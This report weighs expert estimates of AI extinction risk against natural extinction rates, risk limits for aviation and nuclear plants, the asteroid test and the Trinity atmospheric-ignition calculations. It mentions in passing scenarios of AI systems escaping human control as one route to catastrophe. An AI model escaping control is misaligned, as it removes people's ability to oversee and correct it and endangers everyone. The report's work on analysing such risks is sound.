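# Judging acceptable AI risk against natural risks and risks already accepted

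## What it means to judge AI risk against other risks

Some researchers who build artificial intelligence believe it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and several have estimated the probability. To judge whether a given probability is acceptable, people usually compare it with a benchmark, a known risk that serves as a reference point. They have used the rate at which natural events wipe out species, the limits regulators set for reactors and aircraft, the first atomic bomb test, nuclear arsenals, pathogen research, climate targets, and personal choices such as driving or agreeing to a risky operation.

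The question reached a wide public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, posted a resignation message on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The post drew more than 150 million views within days (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend), endorsed the warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. His figure concerns future systems that lack proper safeguards. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers the current risk low. Axios quickly compared the estimate with other risks, writing in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that almost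 nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

Passengers, patients and people who live near a reactor differ in what they stand to gain, how long they bear the risk and whether they agreed to it. Anyone who compares Hubinger's number for AI risk with the risks these groups face has to explain what the comparison is for.

### Four uses of a comparison

People use a benchmark as a ceiling when they argue that AI should be no more dangerous than nature already is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, made this argument in December 2025 testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He asked for confidence that the extinction risk from AI is no worse than the risk from asteroids and similar threats, and said humanity would accept a risk of about one in 100 million a year. Asteroids are part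 of the background risk, which remains whether or not anyone develops a given technology.

Russell also argues that AI should meet the same standard as other dangerous industries. According to The New World, he wants developers to show before releasing a product that the risk of losing control of it is below a defined threshold, much as society demands proof of safety for nuclear plants. Current practice is far from this, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Regulators of aviation and of British nuclear plants state their limits as probabilities of harm, whereas AI companies mostly name levels of capability at which they will add safeguards. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls on regulators to open a public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, modeled on the expert consensus behind aviation's one-in-a-billion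 figure.

A benchmark can also serve as evidence of what risks societies accept. This argument relies on revealed preference, a tolerance inferred from what people or governments do rather than what they say. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes regulators who reason this way. Some reviewed the risks people take in common activities such as driving, and the US nuclear regulator compared reactors with coal plants, the competing source of electricity. The argument is weakest where it moves from "accepted" to "acceptable", because people may tolerate a danger they have never heard of or have been given no way to avoid. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes the two in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). He notes that most proposals for a risk of death small enough to ignore set it at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and adds that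 these are levels people accept, with no objective standing.

Finally, some writers weigh the risk of acting against the risk of not acting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) denies that a risk-free option exists. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, because people will keep dying of disease and old age if nobody builds the technology that might cure them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) puts the danger far lower. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, he dismisses estimates of annihilation as useless but still wants to weigh AI's more ordinary harms against its benefits.

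The same risk estimate can be unacceptable under one of these uses and acceptable under another. A ten per cent risk is far above a ceiling based on natural risks, but someone who thinks the alternative is worse may tolerate it. That does not refute Russell's arithmetic, because the disagreement is about whether benefits count. The common standard complicates this disagreement, since limits for reactors or aircraft already include a judgement about benefits. According to The New World, Russell says people accept the risk of a nuclear meltdown because the benefit is clear and the safeguards are quantifiable. Koessler and colleagues doubt that any existing industry has potential benefits as large as AI's. If they are right, a limit borrowed from another industry could be too strict for AI, though it could be too lax if AI's benefits turn out smaller than promised.

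### The event, the people exposed and the pattern of deaths

Two risks can be compared only if the events are of the same kind. Many people in the debate quote a p(doom), their personal probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but they differ on what counts as comparable. Sebastian Benthall complains about this in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), which starts from a textbook definition of risk as the probability of a dangerous event multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Benthall then asks which outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction. Lambert makes the same complaint about "existential risk", and credits Hubinger with at least having written "kill all humans". The wording matters a great deal to Lambert's own assessment, which treats complete extinction as too improbable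 to be worth discussing but holds that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological disasters deserve a serious debate.

The number of routes to disaster that a risk limit covers also matters. American regulators of rocket launches once set three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. Koessler and colleagues draw the general lesson that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. A figure for extinction risk from AI covers every route, from a deliberately engineered plague to a system that escapes control, so it should not be compared with a limit for a single kind of failure.

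Sometimes AI increases an existing risk rather than creating a new one. For cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the absolute increase in risk that AI causes, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths. The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that some companies compare a new model with their own previous model, and others with a competitor's. If every company does this, each release can appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Extinction caused by rogue AI has no pre-AI baseline, so the increase in that risk equals the total.

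Judging a risk also involves asking who bears it. Regulators commonly set one limit for the risk of death to a given individual and another for accidents that kill many people together, and apply each within a set distance of the site. For American nuclear plants, the individual limit applies within one mile and the societal limit within fifty. Regulators can't draw such a boundary around an AI company, because its product can do harm anywhere. The people exposed to a risk may also not be the ones who profit from it. Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose benefits to the whole country exceed the total harm to health, although the neighbours bear all of the harm and get little of the gain. A calculation that only adds up benefits and harms would approve the factory without accounting for how they are distributed. For Hansson, it makes a moral difference whether people take a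 risk themselves or have it imposed on them. Bystanders to AI development have not chosen its risks in the way that passengers choose the risks of travel when they buy a ticket.

The pattern of deaths raises a more technical difficulty. Analysts often reduce a risk to its expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. In the post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same calculation, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths.

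For road accidents, an expected number of deaths is close to a prediction. In Hansson's example, a region can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Because the accidents are numerous and largely independent, chance evens out, and about 100 more people will die each year under the laxer rule. Extinction either kills everyone or doesn't happen, so the 800 million expected deaths from AI in the calculation are not a possible outcome. Hansson concludes that the usual argument for minimising expected deaths, that it saves the most lives in the long run, does not apply to unique events. He gives the example of nuclear war, which no number of other decisions could average out. The calculation still works well enough for Gowers, who uses it to ask whether a small reduction in risk is worth an effort. But a risk spread over thousands of accidents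 and a risk of a single event with no survivors are not equally acceptable just because their expected deaths are equal.

### From a total chance to a yearly rate

Risk figures rarely cover the same length of time. Aviation limits apply to an hour of flight and nuclear limits to a year of one reactor's operation, whereas Hubinger's figure covers a decade. Limits set per unit of operating time are easy to convert. The American limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, so the limit for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year is about three in a million per year.

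For a total chance spread over several years, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate is the same every year and call it r. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − r, and the chance of getting through t years in a row is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times. If P is the total chance that the event happens within those t years, the chance of getting through them all is also 1 − P. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives

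r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/t)

With P = 0.10 and t = 10, the formula gives r = 1 − 0.9^(0.1), or about 0.0105, so a 10% chance over ten years corresponds to about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough here, but division becomes less accurate as the total probability grows. A 50% chance over ten years is 6.7% a year, while division gives 5%. A hazard rate of 1.05% a year that persisted for a century would give a 65% chance of catastrophe over that century.

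The 1.05% a year is best read as an average over the decade, because Hubinger's statement doesn't imply a constant rate and the remark that current risk is low suggests a rising one. If the risk were negligible for five years and then constant for the next five, the same 10% would amount to almost no risk at first and about 2.1% a year afterwards.

A more fundamental reason for caution is that the danger from AI may be a one-off risk, attached to a single decision or transition rather than to each passing year. In discussing earlier work on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom distinguishes this "transition" risk from a "state" risk, which accumulates for as long as humanity remains in its present condition. Asteroids are a state risk because one can strike in any year. If the danger from AI lies in the first launch of a superintelligent system, a world that survives the launch no longer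 faces that danger, and the century-long projection above would be a mistake. The yearly figure can still be used to compare AI with asteroids or reactors over the same decade, but not to estimate the risk from AI in the decade after.

### Frequencies, bounds, personal probabilities and limits

A risk percentage can be a measured frequency or an upper bound. A measured frequency comes from counting, such as dividing road deaths by the number of people exposed. An upper bound is a value that the true risk is shown not to exceed, not an estimate of the risk. If a type of aircraft has flown a million hours without a crash, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below about three per million hours, because a higher rate would very probably have produced a crash by now. The true rate might still be a thousand times lower. So if an estimate of AI risk is right and exceeds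 the upper bound on a natural risk, the AI risk is larger than the natural risk. An estimate below the bound doesn't show which risk is larger, because the natural risk may be lower still.

A regulatory limit is a decision about how much risk to allow, not a measure of how often harm occurs. A well-run industry may stay far below its limit.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal probability, but Jake Gold, a software engineer, objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that the public takes it for something firmer. He points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one, so the number carries unearned authority. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, had been more guarded in an August interview with Fortune (2026), saying that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more precise would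 be guessing. Axios is more charitable, suggesting that a 10% p(doom) inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Gold is right about the missing track record, but that means the risk is unmeasured, not that it is small. Hansson remarks that for a lay person the chance that the experts are wrong may be the larger part of the danger, and experts can either overestimate or underestimate the risk. Where later comparisons need a number, this report uses 10% over ten years, or about 1.05% a year, to represent what one well-placed insider believes. This figure is an illustration, not an established rate.

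Doubts about the number also weaken some arguments more than others. Russell places the burden of proof on developers, so showing that Hubinger's figure is a guess does little for a developer who cannot demonstrate a much lower one. Russell grants that a reliable percentage is very hard to produce, partly because nobody understands how the systems work, and regards that as a reason against making them more capable. Someone who argues from a trade-off, as Bostrom does, cannot rely on the burden of proof and needs at least a rough estimate for each side of the trade-off. Koessler and colleagues would let such estimates inform a company's decisions but not dictate them, in part because a company that must stay under a limit has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate.

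## Natural extinction rates as a ceiling

Russell's asteroid standard, a limit of about 1 in 100 million a year, comes from his deposition on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, a fellow co-founder of OpenAI. Musk had sued over promises to keep the company a nonprofit, and his lawyers called Russell as a witness. The deposition became public during the 2026 trial, PC Gamer reports, although the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, according to SecurityWeek. In a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasoned from reactor meltdowns to a range of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion.

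The case for such a ceiling starts with asteroids, eruptions and plagues, which people have never been able to opt out of. A technology that posed no more risk than these would at most double a danger that few people think about. People can apply this standard without agreeing on how much AI will be worth or which industry it most resembles. It is also useful when estimates of AI risk are far off. Someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high would still put the chance of extinction over a decade at 0.1%, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. That is higher than the natural rate could plausibly be, given how long humans have survived.

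### The bound from human survival

Nobody can measure the natural rate of human extinction by counting cases, and a sum of the risks from known hazards may be incomplete. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead asked how high the rate from all natural causes could be, given that humans are still here.

If extinction has the same small hazard rate μ every year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), or approximately (1 − μ)^t. This is also the likelihood of μ, meaning the probability of the observed survival if μ were the true rate. A high rate makes 200,000 years of survival very improbable, so surviving that long is evidence against it.

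To get an upper bound, one chooses a likelihood L below which a rate no longer seems credible, sets e^(−μt) equal to L and solves for μ:

μ = −ln(L) / t

The oldest Ethiopian fossils of anatomically modern humans are about 195,000 years old, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take t as 200,000. If L is one in ten, −ln(L) is 2.30 and μ is 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. If L is one in a million, −ln(L) is 13.8 and μ is 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, goes back about 2 million years. Using that figure for t lowers the bound tenfold, to 1 in 870,000 a year when L is one in ten.

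A likelihood of one in ten means that humans would have had a one in ten chance of lasting this long if nature were that dangerous. It is not the probability that nature is that dangerous. This is modest evidence, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call the natural rate only "likely" to be below 1 in 87,000, but "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000. The 1 in 870,000 figure has the weaker level of confidence and also depends on the assumption that earlier species of *Homo* faced the same rate as modern humans.

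The assumption of a constant rate fits the fossil record of many groups of animals reasonably well, and if the rate did vary, the same calculation still bounds its average over the period.

### Survivorship bias

Only a species that has survived long enough to produce scholars can study its own past. If producing scholars takes a very long time, they will always find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world is, because species that died out early left nobody to look. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that this effect leads people to underestimate catastrophic risk. Its example is the asteroid impact that coincided with the end of the dinosaurs. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the kind of mass extinction that made way for humans, so humans were bound to find one of about that size in their past.

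To measure the bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a second event to their model, observerhood, which is when a species becomes able to collect reliable data about its own survival. They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate, counting only histories in which observerhood comes before extinction. The result depends on how observerhood comes about, and they try four possibilities.

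In the simplest model, observerhood has a constant chance θ of arriving each year, as it might if language depended on a lucky mutation. The likelihood of an extinction rate μ becomes

(1 + μ/θ) · e^(−μt) − (μ/θ) · e^(−(μ+θ)t)

When observers tend to appear quickly, θ is large and the formula reduces to the original e^(−μt). The bias is greatest when observers are extremely slow to appear, but even then the likelihood rises only to (1 + μt) · e^(−μt). Solving for μ then changes the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

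The bias stays small because, in a very dangerous world, the species that produce observers do so early. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years but would need a million years on average to produce observers. Almost every such species dies out first, and the few that succeed take only about 1,000 years, so their observers see a short history. Humanity's 200,000-year history is therefore still strong evidence that humans do not live in such a world.

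A second model lets the chance of observers appearing rise over time, perhaps because growing populations speed up cultural change. A third requires several steps in sequence, such as tools, language and writing. In both models, observers could still appear early if the rise is gentle or the steps are few, so the bounds hold. The bounds weaken as the rise gets steeper or the number of steps grows. With an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, it would take about 16 steps to make a 200,000-year survival record typical. The chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years would then be far below one in a trillion, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider unrealistic.

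The fourth model, in which observers take a fixed time τ to develop, can remove the bound entirely. Its likelihood is e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is the full 200,000 years, the exponent is zero and every extinction rate fits the evidence equally well. No species can produce observers sooner than that, so a long record is evidence only that observers exist.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that biological and cultural change always involves chance. If nature's extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had a chance of less than one in 100 million of surviving for 200,000 years. They argue that someone who accepts that much luck in survival can hardly rule out a smaller amount of luck in the timing of science. They also note that modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago,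 but signs of artwork and advanced tools in Africa date from as early as 164,000 years ago. This is evidence against a rigid timetable, but it doesn't show that science could have arrived within 10,000 years, since even those early signs come some 30,000 years after the Ethiopian fossils.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that unobservable catastrophes do not bias estimates from the historical record. This dispute has little effect on the comparison with AI. Under the fixed-time model, if the natural extinction rate were 1.05% a year, the chance of surviving for 220 years after observers appeared would be about one in ten, and the chance of surviving for 1,300 years would be about one in a million. A natural rate that high is credible only if the timetable is fixed and observers appeared within the last few centuries.

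### Checks against other species and known hazards

Evidence from other animals is less affected by survivorship bias, because most of their extinctions didn't affect whether humans would later exist to study them. Fossil studies cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the rate for mammals as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a given species. Another fossil estimate is 0.4, or 1 in 2.5 million. A method that reconstructs family trees from molecular data gives only 1 in 43 million, but critics dispute it.

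All these rates are well below the bounds of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000. But the highest is above the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000, so the rates for mammals in general only partly support that figure. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. But large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with a higher risk of extinction.

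Species closely related to humans lasted for similar lengths of time. *Homo erectus* survived for over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000. The median duration for hominin species, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is 620,000 years based on the fossils alone and 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the record. Modern humans probably drove some of these species to extinction, so this record isn't purely natural.

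The bound would be wrong if a natural hazard struck more often than it allows and killed everyone each time. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit about once in 6 million years. Flood basalts, huge outpourings of lava linked to several mass extinctions, occur once every 20 to 30 million years. Supervolcanoes erupt more often. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, which is close to the loosest bound and about five times as often as the middle one allows. Such eruptions would contradict the bound only if they usually caused extinction, and the evidence is against that. Archaeological traces show that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that volcanologists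 doubt a single eruption could wipe out humanity.

### The asteroid test

Physicists compared man-made risks with asteroids long before Russell did. Around 2000, critics asked whether new experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could conceivably destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) reports that several people involved in policy at the two laboratories discussed an "asteroid test" as a possible justification for going ahead.

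The test starts from the frequency of impacts by asteroids 10 kilometres across, about 1 in 100 million a year. An impact of that size would very probably cause a mass extinction, but humans might survive it. Allowing up to a factor of ten for that uncertainty gives a risk of human extinction between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Under the test, a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. In a more cautious version, the risk must be far below that. Kent endorses neither version, objecting that one danger cannot justify adding another that is easily avoided.

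By this reckoning, Russell's 1 in 100 million is closer to how often giant impacts occur than to how often they cause extinctions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that some researchers expect part of humanity to survive an impact of that size. The stricter end of the range Russell gave in the interview, 1 in a billion, matches the asteroid test.

The physicist Francesco Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, started from the same 1 in 100 million but thought any man-made risk of total catastrophe should be smaller than any natural one. He considered limits from one tenth to one ten-thousandth of the natural risk. Under the strictest limit, he would probably have advised approving a worthwhile project if its risk was reliably below one in a trillion a year.

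Another candidate comes from Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, who corrected for survivorship bias and concluded that natural causes destroy at most one habitable planet every billion years. Discover's *Doomsday Odds Calculated* describes the result. The number is the same as in the asteroid test, but it concerns a different event. An asteroid could kill every human without destroying the planet, so a limit on the destruction of planets is a poor guide to natural extinction risk.

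The table sets the main candidates beside the 1.05% a year that corresponds to Hubinger's 10% over a decade.

| Candidate ceiling | Chance per year | How many times higher 1.05% a year is |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of *Homo sapiens*, near certainty (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | 1 in 14,000 | about 150 |
| Survival of *Homo sapiens*, modest confidence (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | 1 in 87,000 | about 900 |
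| Highest estimate for mammals (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | 1 in 560,000 | about 6,000 |
| Survival of the genus *Homo*, modest confidence (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | 1 in 870,000 | about 9,000 |
| Russell's figure (PC Gamer) | 1 in 100 million | about 1 million |
| Asteroid test (Kent) | 1 in 1 billion | about 10 million |
| Asteroid frequency with a safety margin (Calogero) | 1 in 1 trillion | about 10 billion |

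Hubinger's estimate exceeds every one of these limits, so anyone who shares it doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters for people with much lower estimates. For example, an estimate of a one in a million chance of extinction from AI over ten years implies a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. That is well below all the bounds from human survival, but ten times Russell's limit and a hundred times the limit from the asteroid test.

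Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is a yearly risk. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, compares it with the risk of about one in ten that some chief executives acknowledge, which is 10 million times larger if the time period is ignored. Spread over a decade, a one-in-ten risk is about 1 in 100 per year, or about a million times Russell's limit. This is the upper end of the gap Russell described in the December interview.

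### Where the ceiling should sit

An upper bound on natural extinction risk is useful for showing that an AI risk exceeds the natural one, but it is a lenient limit for AI because the true natural rate may be far lower. In a world of eight billion people, a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year means more than half a million expected deaths a year. Kent proposes that a bound on the danger of an experiment is enough reassurance only for someone who would go ahead knowing the risk was exactly that high. Few people would accept half a million expected deaths a year just because nature might be equally dangerous.

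A defender of the ceiling can use estimates instead of bounds, but these also have weaknesses. The mammal rates describe other species. The asteroid figure covers only one hazard, so it understates the total natural risk if eruptions, diseases or unknown causes add much. The total probably lies between the asteroid figure and the bounds from survival, which differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Anyone who wants a strict limit can defend the low end as a precaution, but the strictness then comes from a policy choice rather than the fossil record.

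If each new technology is allowed to be as dangerous as nature, ten technologies together are allowed to be ten times as dangerous. If each AI company or each model has its own allowance, the total grows even faster. Calogero raised this problem in biology, where small groups can run dangerous experiments. He observed that humanity would be unlikely to last many more centuries if everyone claimed a personal right to a tiny risk of global catastrophe. Even if each person's risk were one in a trillion a year, the six billion people alive at the time would together have run a risk of about 0.6% a year.

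Applying the ceiling to all man-made risks together avoids this, but existing risks may already reach it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their loosest bound. On this reading, AI could add no risk unless other risks fell first. That is harsh, but pollution caps work in a similar way, and a new factory may be refused a permit to discharge into a river that many others already use. At the least, one limit should cover all AI developers together, because the same people bear the combined risk.

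Natural risk is also not fixed. Astronomers have plotted the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a resulting estimate of 1 in 120,000 for such an impact in the coming century, compared with 1 in 5,000 from the long-run average of one every 500,000 years. The estimate is lower because tracking has shown that most of these asteroids are not on a collision course, and deflecting any that are could lower the risk further. A ceiling tied to the current asteroid risk would therefore tighten each time astronomers completed a survey, for reasons unrelated to AI.

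Tying the ceiling to the long-run average solves that problem but leaves a more serious one. Kent points out that the asteroid test treats the natural risk as either unavoidable or small enough to tolerate. Once governments pay to reduce it, neither description fits comfortably. A defender of the ceiling can reply that this objection only justifies lowering it, because if a risk of 1 in 100 million a year is worth spending money to reduce, the acceptable risk from AI should be lower than that.

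Modern conditions might instead raise the natural risk. The survival bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins relay a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bounds leave out how natural threats interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a nuclear power could mistake a small asteroid for an attack. This gap does little to justify a high AI risk. Modern conditions would have to have multiplied the risk from natural hazards at least 150 times for it to reach 1.05% a year today, and nearly all of that risk would then be man-made. It would be strange to allow AI more risk because other human inventions had made natural hazards more dangerous.

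The ceiling also covers only extinction. Neither a plague that killed nine people in ten nor a permanent tyranny would break the species' survival record. The bounds can therefore be compared with Hubinger's estimate, which concerns the death of all humans, but not with a p(doom) that includes other permanent losses. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is less afraid of extinction than of people using AI to oppress and kill one another, and the bounds don't help with those dangers either.

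Even a developer who accepted Russell's limit would struggle to demonstrate compliance. Any argument that a risk is below 1 in 100 million could contain a mistake, and for a new technology the chance of a mistake is usually far greater than 1 in 100 million. Physicists defending colliders could appeal to cosmic rays, which produce similar collisions in nature, but superintelligence has no natural counterpart. Critics told Kent that very strict limits would halt progress. Kent answered that safety rules for nuclear waste already use limits of one in a million a year, that more research could often push a specific risk much lower, and that some experiments might have to wait. This reply is more convincing for a collider, where physicists can name the mechanism they fear, than for AI, where a safety case would have to cover failures nobody has thought of.

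The most basic objection to the ceiling is that it ignores benefits. Asteroids bring none, so it is not obvious why a technology that might cure diseases should be held to the same level of danger. Calogero accepted part of this objection, letting the acceptable probability depend on what a project would achieve. Kent calls it partly fair but argues that benefits can show a risk is worth taking without making it negligible. On that view, a developer whose system exceeds the natural rate must argue openly that the gains justify the danger, rather than dismiss the danger as too small to matter.

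A superintelligent system might protect humanity from asteroids, eruptions and natural plagues, a benefit that can be measured on the same scale as the risk. Suppose it removed natural extinction risk completely and permanently, but building it carried a one-off 10% chance of killing everyone. With a natural extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, it would take about 9,000 years for the extinction risk avoided to match the risk taken. With a rate of 1 in 870,000, it would take about 92,000 years. Both rates are upper bounds, so the true wait would probably be longer. Protection from natural extinction is therefore far too small a gain to justify a risk of that size, and the case for taking it has to rest on what AI could do about disease, ageing and human-made dangers.

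## The first atomic bomb test and particle colliders

Some physics experiments are a closer parallel to the decision about AI than asteroids or eruptions are, because people chose to take the risk. Physicists have occasionally had to calculate whether an experiment could end life on Earth before going ahead with it. The best-known cases are the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, and the opening of a particle collider at Brookhaven in 2000. Both times, someone decided that the physicists' answer was good enough to proceed.

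### Teller's question

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. The physicists already hoped to build a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release energy. Teller pointed out that nitrogen nuclei can also fuse, and air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb started enough of these reactions, they might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and the reaction would spread around the world. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, another member of the group, told this story.

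Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found the danger "incredibly unlikely". According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), Bethe also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he returned. Teller later had Emil Konopinski, a colleague at Los Alamos, study the problem in more detail.

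Bethe said the matter was settled well before the test, code-named Trinity, which took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. His own worry that day was that a component called the initiator would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, wrote afterwards that the flash was so large and lasted so long that for a moment the atmosphere seemed to have caught fire.

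### The energy balance in LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in LA-602, a report dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. It stayed secret until 1973.

They imagined that a bomb had heated a region of air to some extreme temperature, and compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to the air with the rate at which radiation would carry it away. They wanted to know whether there is an ignition temperature, at which the gains exceed the losses, so that the air keeps heating itself and the reaction can spread.

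To estimate the gains, they needed to know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse and how much energy each fusion releases. They had no measurements of how often the nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that fast-moving nuclei fused every time they touched, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most powerful of the common reactions. Later measurements suggest that nuclei fuse at most half as often as they assumed. They also considered hydrogen from clouds of steam over the oceans, and judged it less dangerous than nitrogen.

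The losses come from electrons, which have broken free of their atoms in air this hot. Nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons in collisions, and the electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. This radiation escapes without heating the air next to the fireball because air is transparent to it.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy losses to gains the safety factor. It is in the thousands at the lower end of the temperatures they considered and falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Even on the exaggerated assumptions, the air at that temperature would lose about 60% more energy than fusion supplied. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains".

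They found the low value worrying, so they also asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to 100 billion degrees. The fastest particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a fireball with a smaller radius would lose much of its energy through its edges. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature would take roughly a million times as much energy as the Trinity bomb released. Even if someone built a bomb large enough, radiation leaving such a large fireball would hit hot electrons and carry off still more energy, through a process called Compton scattering.

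The report ends less firmly. The three physicists allowed for a "distant" chance that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than the one they had analysed. They added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental evidence made further work "highly desirable". *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) presents this as a doubt that the project ignored when it went ahead in July 1945. The report was written a year later, so it doesn't support that reading, and Bethe remembered no such doubt. But some evidence does support Häggström. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. However, Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and had a motive for making it look safe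 by comparison.

In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, showed that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. The oceans could ignite only if they contained 20 times as much deuterium as they do, and even then only with a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Compton's threshold

Few people outside the project knew about the question until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. As Kent relates it, Compton had decided not to proceed with the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and calculations then put it slightly lower.

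Other writers, including Horgan, give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Horgan also describes it as the result of the calculation rather than a limit set beforehand. Three in a million is better supported, because Kent cites Buck's article itself and Nautilus independently gives the same number, also as a threshold.

Compton may never have set such a threshold. Many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote that igniting the atmosphere "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When Kent asked about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

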